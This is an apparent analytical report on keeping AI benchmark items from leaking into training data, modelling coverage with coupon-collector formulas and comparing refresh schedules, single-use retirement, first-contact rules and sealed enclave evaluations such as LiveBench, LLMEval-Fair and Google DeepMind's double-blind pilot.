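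The Los Angeles Times reported that Kaplan claimed to have 70% to 80% of the questions. If that is right, the pool contained 250 to 290 questions. The August group had seen the earlier pool, so 18 people collected the list. If every question was equally likely to come up, the coupon-collector formula implies that each of them had to bring back only about 20 questions. If some questions were more likely than others, they would have needed more, because more of what they remembered would have been repeats.

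A cheat would not have needed such a long list. According to FairTest, ETS's president admitted in her deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. That is much easier to explain if some questions are popular than if all are equally likely to appear, in which case two captured sessions from a pool of 1,000 would reveal only a tenth of the next test. The small size of the GRE pool would also have helped, and so might the choice of memorisers. They were employees of a test-preparation company who presumably did well, so the program would have steered them all towards the same hard questions.

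Kaplan had an interest in making the breach look easy. Ferreira told reporters that there was no organised plan and that a normal student could have done the same. Motz found this puzzling, given the size of the operation. He suggested that Kaplan might have exaggerated the danger to force the exam off the market, because the company was behind in preparing courses for computerised tests. But he accepted Kaplan had proved its main point that questions reappeared often enough for people to memorise them and pass them on.

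ETS began to rotate pools in January 1995 and developed new ones faster. Zhang and Chang later worked out when several pools are safer than one (*The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, 2005). ETS also studied how to detect suspicious answers, and Liu, Han and Li continue this research with a method for spotting leaked questions (*Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, 2019). Kaplan settled ETS's lawsuit by agreeing to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising ETS questions, without admitting that it had broken the law (Viadero, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, 1998).

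### Effective bank size

Duolingo has to watch for the same weaknesses in its high-stakes English test. Von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the measures it uses in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*. The main one is effective bank size, n/g, which is the number of complete sessions an operator could give before it had to repeat an item. They recommend at least 20 for high-stakes tests, and regard a value below 10 as constrained and one above 50 as robust. The worked pool, with 1,000 items and 50 per session, has an effective bank size of 20, the recommended minimum.

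The operator gets 20 sessions without a repeat only if it sets used items aside after each session. If it instead draws each session's items at random from the whole pool, the second session has a 93% chance of repeating at least one item from the first.

Effective bank size also determines how fast the bank leaks, because it is the n/g in the formula for the number of sessions needed to reach a given coverage. Under a 10% coverage cap, the recommended minimum effective size of 20 allows about two fully captured sessions, a size of 50 allows five, and the LLMEval-Fair bank's effective size of 220 allows 23. Because server logs can capture whole sessions, a bank that is large enough for human candidates may be far too small for AI models.

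Duolingo calculates the measure for each type of question and then averages the results, weighting them by testing time. The average can be high even when one type has a small effective bank. If two types of question take equal time and have effective bank sizes of 38 and 2, the average is 20, but one captured session reveals half of the smaller bank.

None of this accounts for popular items, so von Davier and colleagues add a correction based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. If p_i is item i's share of all the items served, the correction factor is

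effective bank use = e^H / n, where H = −Σ p_i·ln p_i.

The factor equals 1 when the operator uses all items equally and approaches 0 in a large bank as use concentrates on very few items. Multiplying it by the effective bank size gives the adjusted effective bank size. In their example, a bank with an effective size of 40 and a factor of 0.25 is equivalent to only 10 sessions.

In the worked pool, if 20% of the items get half the use, the factor is 0.80 and the adjusted size falls from 20 to 16. If 10% of the items get 90% of the use, the factor is 0.17 and the adjusted size is about 3.4. Using 3.4 to estimate overlap gives too low a rate, because entropy gives more weight to rarely used items than overlap does. An evenly used pool with an effective size of 3.4 would have an overlap rate of 29%, but the actual rate is 41%, the same as in an evenly used pool with an effective size of 2.5.

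Exam operators also limit how often any single item appears. Von Davier and colleagues give an exposure rate of about 0.20 as a common ceiling for high-stakes tests. Each of the 100 very popular items appears in 45% of sessions, which exceeds this ceiling. But an operator could stay within the ceiling and still build every session from the same 250 items, each appearing 20% of the time. The bank would have an effective size of 20 and an adjusted size of 5. After four captured sessions, served coverage would be 59%, compared with 19% if the operator used all 1,000 items equally.

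Duolingo therefore also tracks the fraction of rarely used items, those with less than 3% of the exposure they would get if all items were used equally. That fraction would include the 750 idle items in this example but not the 900 unpopular items in the earlier one, which get 11% of an equal share. An operator needs several of these measures because each misses some uneven use.

Overall figures can also look perfect even when similar candidates see many of the same items. Suppose an adaptive test divides candidates into five equal groups by ability and gives each group its own 200 items. Every item has an overall exposure rate of 5%, and the adjusted bank size is a full 20, but within a group each item appears in a quarter of the sessions. Someone who captures four sessions from one group has 68% of the items in that group's next test. A developer's successive models might well fall into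 the same group.

Duolingo checks for this with maximum conditional exposure, the highest exposure rate of any item among candidates of similar ability. *S2A3* (2026) reports on controlling both kinds of exposure in 100,000 simulated sessions of an adaptive test. The target was for no item to appear in more than 1% of sessions overall or 10% within an ability group. The highest overall rates slightly exceeded the target, at 1.09% to 1.24%, while the highest conditional rates stayed below 6%. The adjusted bank sizes were around 300.

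Spreading use this evenly can make a test less precise, because it requires skipping the most informative question more often. Duolingo runs simulations before each significant change to its question bank to find an acceptable balance between even use and precision.

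## The case for rotating on a schedule

If the operator replaces items at a steady rate, a collector's coverage eventually levels off, because replacements remove coverage as fast as new draws add it. The operator can calculate that level from the leak and replacement rates, without knowing which items have leaked. This is the main argument for a schedule, because operators can seldom see a leak happen. Except where the text credits a source, the figures again come from formulas for an idealised pool.

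### Where coverage settles

Suppose a collector makes λ draws per week from the pool, with equal odds for every live item. The operator replaces r randomly chosen items per week with new ones that start out secret.

Take one place in the pool and trace its history back to the most recent event there, which was either a draw or a replacement. If it was a draw, the collector holds the item that is there now. If it was a replacement, the item is still secret. Draws hit any one place at a rate of λ/n and replacements at a rate of r/n, so the chance that the latest event was a draw is

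steady coverage = λ/(λ + r).

To keep this at a cap θ, the operator needs

r = λ(1 − θ)/θ.

Capping the leaked share of the pool at 50% takes one replacement per draw, capping it at 10% takes nine, and capping it at 1% takes 99. The pool size n cancels out, so a pool of 120 items needs as many new items per week as a pool of 220,000 if both leak at the same rate. That rate depends on how many items the operator serves and how many of them collectors keep.

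Pool size does affect how quickly coverage reaches its steady level. A new pool's expected coverage after t weeks is the steady level multiplied by 1 − e^(−(λ + r)t/n). With 1,000 items, five draws and 45 replacements a week, the steady level is 10%, and coverage takes about 60 weeks to reach 9.5%. With 10,000 items and the same weekly rates, it would take more than 11 years.

Two recent variants of the coupon-collector problem describe this process. In the clumsy version, which Attrill and Garoni analyse, each step picks a coupon type at random, and the collector either gains a copy or loses every copy of that type. This matches random replacement exactly if a loss represents the operator replacing an item. By their formulas, a collector who never loses coupons needs 7,485 steps on average to complete a set of 1,000, and one loss in every 10,000 steps adds only about 100 steps. With nine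 replacements per draw, the average rises to about 10^1,000 steps, so in practice the collector will never hold the whole pool at once.

An operator cares more about whether coverage stays near its steady level. Cruciani and Dudeja prove that it does for their careless collector, who draws one coupon per round and then loses each held coupon with a small probability. If this probability is c/n, which corresponds to an average of c replacements per draw, coverage settles near 1/(1 + c), the earlier formula with c = r/λ. It then stays close to this level for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n.

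For a pool of 220,000 items and nine replacements per draw, their bound gives a 95% chance that coverage stays between 8% and 12% for 10^27 draws. For a pool of 1,000, the same bound is too loose to be useful, so an operator with a pool that size has to calculate its safety margin another way.

### An experiment with moving servers

The same formula appeared earlier in computer security, where researchers also tested it. *Moving-target Defense against Botnet Reconnaissance and an Adversarial Coupon-Collection Model* (Fleck, Kesidis and colleagues, 2017) studies how to protect a website from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that floods its target with traffic. Visitors reach the site through intermediate servers called proxies. Most of the hijacked devices are too simple to follow a redirection, so a small number of more capable ones find the proxies' current addresses and pass them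 on. The defender keeps changing the addresses. In this report's terms, the proxies are the items, each probe is a draw, and a change of address is a replacement.

In their main model, all m proxies change address together at random moments, δ times per unit of time on average. If the botnet makes β probes per unit of time, the average share of current addresses that it knows is

β/(β + mδ).

The product mδ is the average number of addresses replaced per unit of time, so the formula is again λ/(λ + r). They also prove that it holds if each change affects only a random part of the set.

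They built a prototype with 25 proxies on Amazon's cloud service and measured how many addresses the bots knew.

| Average probes between changes | Share known, by the formula | Share known in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 25 | 50% | 48% |
| 50 | 67% | 62% |

The formula's estimate was slightly too high each time, which would be an error on the safe side for an operator. The system in these tests assigned proxies to bots at random, so the results support the formula under random draws but cannot show that test items leak at random.

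Replacing the whole pool at random times gives the same average coverage as replacing single items at random times, but coverage varies far more. With nine replacements per draw, a pool whose items all change together averages 10% coverage, but its coverage is above 10% for 39% of the time and above 20% for 13%. When each item is replaced independently, the number of covered items in Fleck and colleagues' model follows a binomial distribution. For a pool of 1,000 items with an average coverage of 10%, the standard deviation of coverage is slightly under one percentage point.

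### Retiring the oldest items first

Random replacement is wasteful. When coverage is 10%, nine out of ten items the operator discards are still secret. The operator may not know which items have leaked, but it knows how old each one is, and older items have had more time to leak.

Suppose the operator always replaces the oldest item. Every item then stays live for the same time, L = n/r. At any moment the ages of the live items are spread evenly between 0 and L. The collector holds an item of age a with probability 1 − e^(−λa/n), and averaging this over all ages gives

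mean coverage = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = λL/n.

Here x is the average number of times the collector draws an item during its life. It equals λ/r, so pool size cancels out again. For a low cap, mean coverage is close to x/2.

Keeping the mean leaked share at 10% requires x to be about 0.215, or 4.7 replacements per draw, roughly half as many as random replacement needs. An item due for replacement has a 19% chance of having leaked, compared with 10% for an item chosen at random, so each scheduled replacement removes nearly twice as many leaked items on average as a random one.

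No other way of setting lifetimes in advance does better. To prove this, let the lifetimes vary at random around an average of L, independently of what leaks. An item that lives for ℓ weeks stays secret for an expected

g(ℓ) = (n/λ) × (1 − e^(−λℓ/n)) weeks.

Over the long run, the secret share of the pool is the average of g(ℓ) divided by L. Each extra week of life adds less secret time than the week before, because the item is more likely to have leaked by then. The function g is therefore concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average, so

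average of g(ℓ) ≤ g(L).

The two sides are equal only when every item stays in the pool for exactly L weeks. A fixed lifetime therefore gives the lowest mean coverage for a given number of replacements. Random replacement does worse because it keeps some items long after they have probably leaked and discards others almost unused.

The operator could also give every item the same lifetime by swapping the whole pool at regular intervals. Averaged over time, this gives the same coverage as replacing the oldest item first, but coverage rises from zero after each swap to a peak just before the next. If the average is 10%, the peak is 19%. Keeping the peak under 10% takes about 9.5 replacements per draw.

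| Coverage cap | Random item | Oldest item first | Whole pool at once, peak under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 per draw | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.65 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.63 | 1.44 |

The advantage of whole-pool swaps is that everyone tested between two swaps faces the same pool. But developers who know the dates can ask for a test just before a swap, when coverage is highest. Fleck and colleagues chose random timing for their defence partly because an attacker may learn a regular schedule. Replacing the oldest item first avoids this problem because mean coverage is the same every week.

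An operator that could see each capture would need far fewer replacements. At 10% coverage, each draw adds an average of 0.9 items to the collector's stock, so removing 0.9 held items per draw would be enough to keep coverage there. The other 3.8 replacements per draw are needed because the operator doesn't know which items have leaked. *The Expiring Coupon Collector Sliding-Window Surjection Flux and Rare-Entry Laws* (Long, 2026) analyses a related game in which each coupon lapses a fixed number of draws after the collector last obtained it. To copy that rule, the operator would have to know when each capture happened. Under a schedule, the operator counts from the day an item enters the pool instead.

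### A schedule for a pool of 1,000

Suppose the operator runs one session of 50 items per week and the collector keeps a tenth of them, or five draws per week. With 1,000 items and a target of 10% mean coverage, each item can stay live for about 43 weeks, so the operator has to write 23 new items a week, or about 1,200 a year. Replacing items at random would take 45 new items a week. If the operator instead swaps the whole pool at once and keeps peak coverage under 10%, it has to swap every 21 weeks, which takes about 47 new items a week.

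The operator should start replacing items in the first week, even though all the items are still new. Mean coverage then climbs gradually to 10% over the first 43 weeks and stays there. In the earlier scoring example, the model's expected score would rise from 60% to 64% at most.

The schedule also works fairly well if the guess about the capture probability is wrong. Mean coverage settles at 19% if the collector keeps a fifth of what it sees instead of a tenth, and at 5% if it keeps a twentieth. If the pool never changed, every item would eventually leak at any of these rates. An operator that doesn't want to guess can assume the collector keeps every item, but would then need to add 233 new items a week.

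Items that are used more often should be retired sooner. In the earlier example, 100 popular items receive 90% of the draws. If every item stays live for 43 weeks, pool coverage is below 7%, but served coverage is about 50% because the popular items leak much faster. To bring served coverage down to 10%, the operator should retire popular items after about five weeks and the others after more than seven years. This means replacing 21 popular items and two others per week. The total of 23 is the same as before because pool size cancels out within each group. An operator can therefore use its best items more often without writing more items overall, provided that it replaces them with equally good ones and retires items based on use as well as age.

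If coverage averages 10%, it will still be above 10% about half the time. If the draws arrive independently at random, the standard deviation is again just under one percentage point. To be 95% sure that coverage is below 10% at a given moment, the operator needs a mean of about 8.5%. That shortens the lifetime to 36 weeks and raises the number of new items to 28 a week.

Even then, coverage would be above the cap about 5% of the time, or two to three weeks in an average year. To have at least a 90% chance of keeping coverage below 10% at every weekly check for ten years, the operator should aim for about 7%, which takes 34 new items a week.

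These margins assume that items leak independently. If the provider instead logs complete sessions, one in every ten, the standard deviation rises to about five percentage points. If someone stole an entire pool, the margin would be far too small.

### The delay before a model is tested

The schedule so far is based on a scraper that can use each item as soon as it collects it. But developers cannot train a model on items that leak after its training cutoff, and they need time after the cutoff to finish and release the model.

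There is some evidence that the training cutoff matters. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that models do much worse on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces that appeared after the models' training cutoff. On earlier problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Let D be the delay between the cutoff and the test. Items younger than D were not in the pool at the cutoff, so the model cannot have trained on them. An item of age a, if older than D, had only a − D weeks in which to leak into the training data. With oldest-first replacement, averaging over all ages gives

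training coverage = ((L − D)/L) × [1 − (1 − e^(−y))/y], where y = λ(L − D)/n.

In the worked schedule, with a 43-week lifetime, a 26-week delay reduces coverage from 10% to about 1.6%. Only 39% of the live items are old enough to have leaked in time, and the model holds about 4% of those.

If the lifetime is no longer than the delay, training coverage is zero, because every item the model could have trained on has left the pool by the time of the test. This is the best guarantee a schedule can give, since it does not depend on the draw rate or the capture probability and holds even if the whole pool leaks at once. With a 26-week delay, a pool of 1,000 items needs 39 new ones per week to meet this condition.

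The operator has to replace all n items within D weeks, which takes fewer than five new items per week for a pool of 120. A larger pool gives more protection against chance but needs more new items per week to maintain this guarantee.

An operator that worries only about training could instead use the delay to write fewer new items. It could keep each item live for 89 weeks, write 11 a week and still hold training coverage at 10%. A scraper would then have about 19% of the pool, and a model with web search might too.

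The delay also affects comparisons between models. A model tested 13 weeks after its cutoff has training coverage of about 5%, versus 1.6% for one tested after 26 weeks. Under the earlier scoring assumption, this gives the model with the later cutoff a 1.4-point advantage. The operator could remove this advantage by testing each model only on items written after its cutoff. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench makes this possible by recording when each problem appeared, according to systems-analysis.ru.

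To rely on the delay, the operator has to know the cutoff. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* estimates the earliest probable limit of a model's knowledge by asking it more than 1,700 questions about events reported in the news between January 2021 and October 2025. But to guarantee zero coverage, the operator needs the latest date on which anything could have entered the training data, including data the developer added after the main training run. An operator who uses too early a date will overestimate the delay and keep items live for too long.

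### Several pools or one

Exam operators often rotate whole pools, as ETS did after Kaplan's employees memorised its questions. Zhang and Chang compared several pools with one large pool when many candidates share questions, assuming that the program picks questions at random. They measured security by the expected number of leaked questions a candidate meets, and worked out when several pools are more secure. They also proposed an adjusted-pool design that is more secure than either arrangement.

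The conditions matter because splitting a pool does not by itself lower average served coverage. Suppose an operator splits 1,000 items into four pools of 250 and picks one at random for each session of 50, and a collector has captured two sessions. If both came from the pool that the next session uses, served coverage is 36%. If only one did, it is 20%, and if neither did, it is zero. The average is 9.75%, the same as without the split.

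The operator gains only if the captured sessions and the later test tend to come from different pools, for example because the operator changes pools every few months. But a scraper keeps its copies while a pool is out of use, and a new model may have trained on them by the time the pool returns, so rotating among the same few pools only delays the leak. In the formulas for steady coverage, an item counts as replaced only if the operator never uses it again.

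Giving each developer its own pool can increase coverage, the share of a pool's tests that a developer holds. Suppose five developers make one draw each per week and do not share what they capture. If they all draw from one pool of 1,000 tests, with 23 replacements per week, each developer holds only about 2% of it. If the operator divides the same tests and replacements into five separate pools, each developer holds 10% of its own pool. Coverage is lower in the shared pool because each replacement can remove a test that several developers have captured. The advantage of separate pools is that if one developer steals its whole pool, the others remain secure.

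Using several pools can also help by spreading use more evenly across questions. Lim (2011), in *The effectiveness of using multiple item pools to increase test security*, simulated adaptive tests with banks of 420 and 720 questions, arranged as one, two or three pools. With two or three pools, the tests used the bank more evenly, controlled exposure better and measured ability just as precisely. Lim then assumed that every candidate knew the most exposed questions. Measurement was more precise when each of those questions belonged to only one pool than when the pools shared some of them.

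### LiveBench and LLMEval-Fair

LiveBench, a benchmark of mathematics, coding, reasoning and language tasks, has one of the clearest published refresh policies. White and colleagues planned to replace an average of one-sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set would change about every six months. They chose which tasks to replace mainly by age and by how easy they were for current models. Choosing by age is close to oldest-first replacement. Replacing easy tasks keeps the test difficult and may also remove some leaked questions, since a leak makes a question easier.

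Under LiveBench's policy, new questions became public after one month, so about five-sixths (83%) of the live set was always public. Protection against training on the questions therefore depended almost entirely on the delay between a model's training cutoff and its test. If a model was tested on the day of its cutoff, up to 83% of the questions could be in its training data. After three months the figure would be 33%, and after five months it would be zero. A six-month question lifetime is therefore reasonable for models that cannot search the web, as long as their developers release them at least five months after the cutoff.

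The early updates were slower than planned. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. At 132 a month, replacing the whole pool takes about seven and a half months, and the delay needed for zero training coverage rises to about six and a half months. White and colleagues said they might replace questions faster if interest in the benchmark grew.

They also checked whether the changes disturbed the results. The rank correlation between successive versions, which measures how well two orderings agree, was above 0.997, and average scores fell by about 1.2%. This suggests that rotation need not make results impossible to compare. But most of the questions stayed the same between versions, so a complete refresh would be a harder test.

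LiveBench's current practice is less clear. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, which documents a version in a UK government collection of evaluations, still describes a complete refresh every six months and a delay before the newest questions become public. SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, which summarizes the project's code repository, also lists monthly releases, but dates the most recent public questions to 25 November 2024. If that is still correct, either updates have slowed or the operators now keep new questions private for much longer than a month. This matters because current models could easily have trained on questions that became public two years ago, while private questions would be better protected than under the original policy.

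Users can also undo a refresh by going back to retired questions. The Inspect Evals version lets them do this by choosing an earlier release by date. An operator that publishes its old questions has to persuade people to report results only on the current set.

LLMEval-Fair (Zhang et al.), the Chinese benchmark with the bank of 220,000 questions, relies more on continuously adding questions than on removing them. If an operator adds r items a week and never retires any, coverage tends towards λ/(λ + r), the same level as with random replacement, because in both cases new items dilute what the collector holds. This approach is slow because the bank has to grow a great deal before the additions make much difference. Oldest-first replacement would reach lower coverage with the same number of new items.

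New questions also have to differ enough from the old ones. The bank began with 78,009 original questions, and a language model produced variants of them, for example by turning each four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions. A collector who has the original may be able to answer all four, so swapping one variant for another might barely reduce how many questions the collector can answer. LiveBench has a similar weakness. A program generates many of its tasks, so replacements are quick to produce, but a model may learn the pattern behind them.

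Zhang and colleagues offer further evidence that a changing test can give stable results. They scored each model relative to the best one on the same questions, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the test with new random samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions. All the samples came from one bank, so this shows that rankings can stay the same when the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones.

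LLMEval, the team behind the benchmark, has published the question bank but still called it proprietary when announcing that a 2026 conference had accepted the paper. Coverage for anyone who downloaded the bank will fall only as the team adds private questions or retires the published ones.

While the bank was private, LLMEval-Fair combined random sampling with software that tracks each question from allocation to completion and prevents it from appearing again, within a session or in a later one. Over 30 months, the team collected more than 180,000 evaluation data points from nearly 60 models. If each data point is one model's answer to one question, and no question appeared twice, the study would have used up about four-fifths of the bank.

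## The case for retiring served items or sealing the pool

A refresh schedule relies on an estimate of how many exposed items leak. An operator can avoid needing that estimate by recording exactly which items it has served, to whom and when, and using those records to keep exposed items out of later tests, as LLMEval-Fair's software did. It can also run the test inside a sealed system, so that the developer never sees the items. Figures without a cited source come from the same idealised model as before.

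### Retiring items after use

The strictest rule is to serve each item once and then retire it. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006), a conference paper from the exam company Pearson VUE, describes exams for people that work this way, using disposable items that appear in only one administration.

If the operator retires each item after serving it, a collector can keep everything it sees and still hold none of the live items. Only leaks outside the tests, such as theft from the operator, can raise its coverage. The operator must add one new item for every item served, so the pool in the worked example, which serves 50 items a week, would need 50 new ones a week.

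A schedule may need more or fewer. Oldest-first replacement takes 1/x new items per draw, where x is the average number of times the collector draws an item during its life. Each exposure produces q draws on average, so the schedule needs

new items per exposure = q/x.

Retiring items on use takes exactly one new item per item served, so it needs fewer new items than the schedule whenever the capture probability q is greater than x. For a coverage cap of 10%, x is about 0.215, so the break-even capture probability is about 21%. It falls to 10% for a cap of 5% and to 2% for a cap of 1%. If the operator accepts coverage above 37%, x is greater than 1, and the schedule needs fewer new items even if the collector keeps every item served.

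At the break-even point, both rules require the same number of new items, but retirement on use protects the pool better. It leaves the collector with none of the pool, compared with 10% under the schedule.

An operator can also count uses without stopping at one. Suppose it retires each item after k uses. The item is certainly secret before its first use, secret with probability 1 − q before its second, and with probability (1 − q)² before its third. Averaging over all k uses gives

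served coverage = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)^k)/(kq).

If q is 10%, allowing three uses per item keeps served coverage at 9.7%. The table shows how many new items are needed per week to stay within a 10% cap when the operator serves 50 items a week.

| Capture probability | Oldest-first schedule | Limit on uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7 | 4.5 (11 uses per item) |
| 5% | 12 | 10 (5 uses) |
| 10% | 23 | 17 (3 uses) |
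| 20% | 47 | 25 (2 uses) |
| 50% | 117 | 50 (1 use) |
| 100% | 233 | 50 (1 use) |

Retiring items after a set number of uses works better than retiring them on a schedule, because random selection serves some items far more often than others in the same number of weeks. But an operator that allows more than one use per item has to guess q again, and if the guess is too low, coverage can rise above the cap.

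Single use needs far fewer new items if the operator tests several models together. If ten models receive the same 50 items before those items are retired, the ten sessions use 50 new items instead of 500. The collector gets ten chances to capture each item, so the break-even capture probability at a 10% cap drops from 21% to about 2.4%.

Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an event along these lines in *LLM Olympiad*. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before the organisers reveal any tasks, or even the types of task. The organisers would run every entry through the same software, then publish the tasks and the scoring code. A developer's servers might still log the tasks during the event, but by then the developer could no longer change its entry.

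### Testing on items newer than the model

An operator that worries only about models training on its test items can reuse an item many times, as long as it tests each model on items written after that model's training cutoff. If a test comes 26 weeks after the cutoff, the operator needs 50 items written in those 26 weeks, or about two per week, and every model with the same delay can take the same 50. Making a whole pool of 1,000 items newer than the cutoff would take 39 per week.

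The saving comes from serving the same few items repeatedly. With one session a week, each item would appear 26 times, and a scraper that kept a tenth of the items in each session would hold an average of 64% of each test. The method therefore offers little protection against a model that can look up leaked items during the test.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) compared models' scores on programming-contest problems released before and after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o did worse on problems released in or after November 2023, its official cutoff. A DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems released in May 2023, but almost none from September. Codestral's score fell from 36.5% on problems released up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

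Contamination may not explain all of these declines, because later contests tend to be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) adjusts for this by using control models whose cutoffs fall after the newest problem. These models could have trained on every problem, so if they score lower on later problems, those problems must be harder. After this adjustment, the gap for one version of DeepSeek-V3 was about five percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The clearest signs of contamination appeared around April and May 2024 rather than at the model's July cutoff, so the paper does not count this as a detection.

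An operator therefore cannot reliably find a model's cutoff from a drop in its scores. Published cutoff dates are also approximate. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses cutoffs that are accurate only to the month, and places GPT-4o's in October 2023 instead of November. A gap of a month or two between the stated cutoff and the oldest item would cover errors of that size, but not newer data added later in training.

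A set of dated problems also loses its value as models' training cutoffs advance. According to *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, the sixth release of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), published in March, used the 175 problems dated between 1 January and 1 May 2025. A model with a training cutoff in mid-2025 or later has no unseen problems left in that release. Reporting the date range lets readers check this, but the test still needs new problems at least as often as developers move their cutoffs.

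### Counting only the first encounter

A third option is to serve an item to many developers, but only once to each. The AI data company Scale AI adopted a rule of this kind for its SEAL Leaderboards, which rank models on private question sets. At their launch in May 2024, Scale (2024) said a model was normally eligible only if its developer had never had a model tested on those prompts. It allowed exceptions for major launches where it thought the risk was low, but said it would show those results in grey with a warning.

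In October 2026 the Scale Labs website still required that models be featured only the "FIRST TIME" an organisation encounters the prompts. In practice, though, the rule does not limit each developer to one result per leaderboard. On the same page, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both appear on a test of restructuring code, and three of Meta's Muse models appear on a test of financial reasoning. Scale may have changed the prompts between tests or made exceptions, and some of its leaderboards use open datasets that the rule was always unlikely to protect.

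Exam operators have a more flexible form of retirement, which Zara calls turning items "off". The operator logs every item a candidate has seen and withholds those items if the candidate returns, while other candidates can still receive them. Zara reports that the operators of one national exam were gathering evidence that candidates used their first attempt to study the questions and tried seriously only on later attempts.

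Using each item once with every AI developer before retiring it takes fewer new items than retiring it after a single use. If five developers take turns in the weekly sessions, each item can serve all five, so the operator needs 10 new items a week instead of 50. Each developer still sees only items that are new to it, provided the developers share nothing with each other.

That condition may not hold. If a scraper captures a tenth of all exposures and every developer trains on what it posts, the average developer would already have 18% of its next test. The operator also has to know whose model it is testing. Zara notes that some exam candidates change their personal details so the operator won't match them to their earlier attempts, and a developer could do something similar by submitting a model under another name.

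Besides limiting leaks, first-contact rules prevent developers from choosing their best result, because only the first one counts. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that developers tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and disclosed only the best.

### Sealing the test

To test a proprietary model, an evaluator ordinarily has to either send its questions to the developer or obtain the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), which developers rarely agree to hand over. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that required neither. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it double-blind because the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the questions.

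The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the company that owns the computer cannot normally read what is inside. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, so that people elsewhere can check what is running before they send it anything. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

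1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and the two agree to proceed.
2. One of them starts and pays for the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to work with.
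5. Each side uploads its real files and code. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they have agreed should receive it.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's cloud service and held Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these reserved prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content. OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software that coordinates the two sides, describes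 an earlier trial in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial, in 2024, used only public material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the old model GPT-2 on part of a public biology dataset.

Sealing a test pool brings the capture probability close to zero without using up any items. It also reduces the number of items a refresh schedule must replace, because that number depends only on the remaining exposures. If the operator of the pool in the worked example sealed nine out of ten sessions, it could keep coverage at 10% with about two new items a week instead of 23.

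The seal still requires trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude, and that the chip maker will keep its keys safe. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint report, and that outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Some of the code that ran Gemini was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or rely on the approved list to restrict it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

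These gaps are not evidence that Google saw the prompts. Google would have had to obtain them deliberately, whereas an ordinary service can log prompts by accident. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence of protection against accidental leaks than against a determined developer. Running the enclave on a rival's cloud and having an independent service verify it would reduce the remaining need to trust Google, but the uninspected code would still be a problem.

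Sealing is also hard to arrange. Trask and colleagues say that most of the burden comes from legal agreements and code review, and put the extra computation at less than 5%. The pilot needed only one graphics processor, and the team has yet to extend the method to the multi-processor clusters that the largest models need.

### Exposure and compromise

Zara's main argument counts against retiring items after a single use. An exposed item may still be good if nobody who saw it kept it or passed it on. One showing to the wrong candidate can spoil an item, while another item may be shown to hundreds of thousands of people and remain usable. If q is 10%, nine out of ten items retired after one use are still secret.

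Zara therefore calls an item "compromised" only if its performance has changed, usually because candidates find it easier, and there is good reason to blame overexposure or the spread of its content outside the exam. Even a compromised item may hardly affect scores. In the earlier example, where a model answers 60% of unseen items correctly, one leaked item in a test of 50 raises the expected score by only 0.8 points.

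Waiting for this kind of evidence works less well with AI models, whose developers can log every item in full. Zara's definition also excludes items that become easier because candidates have learned more about the subject. New models improve so quickly that many items become easier without any leak, and an operator would struggle to tell the two causes apart. The operator might publish several inflated scores before it had enough evidence.

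How much the waste matters depends on what the items cost. An operator that can generate good questions cheaply loses little by discarding them after one use, but one that pays experts for days of work on each question has more reason to use each several times or to seal its tests. Zara remarks that never showing an item to anyone guarantees its safety but makes it unusable. Sealing the test comes close to that guarantee while still allowing the operator to use the item.

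### Comparing models and checking the test

Retiring items quickly makes it harder to tell whether a new model is better than an old one, since the two take different tests. Suppose both models answer about 60% of items correctly. If each takes a separate set of 50, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points from chance alone. If they take the same set and tend to get the same items right (a correlation of 0.5), the standard deviation falls to about 7 points. Separate sets would need 100 items each to match that.

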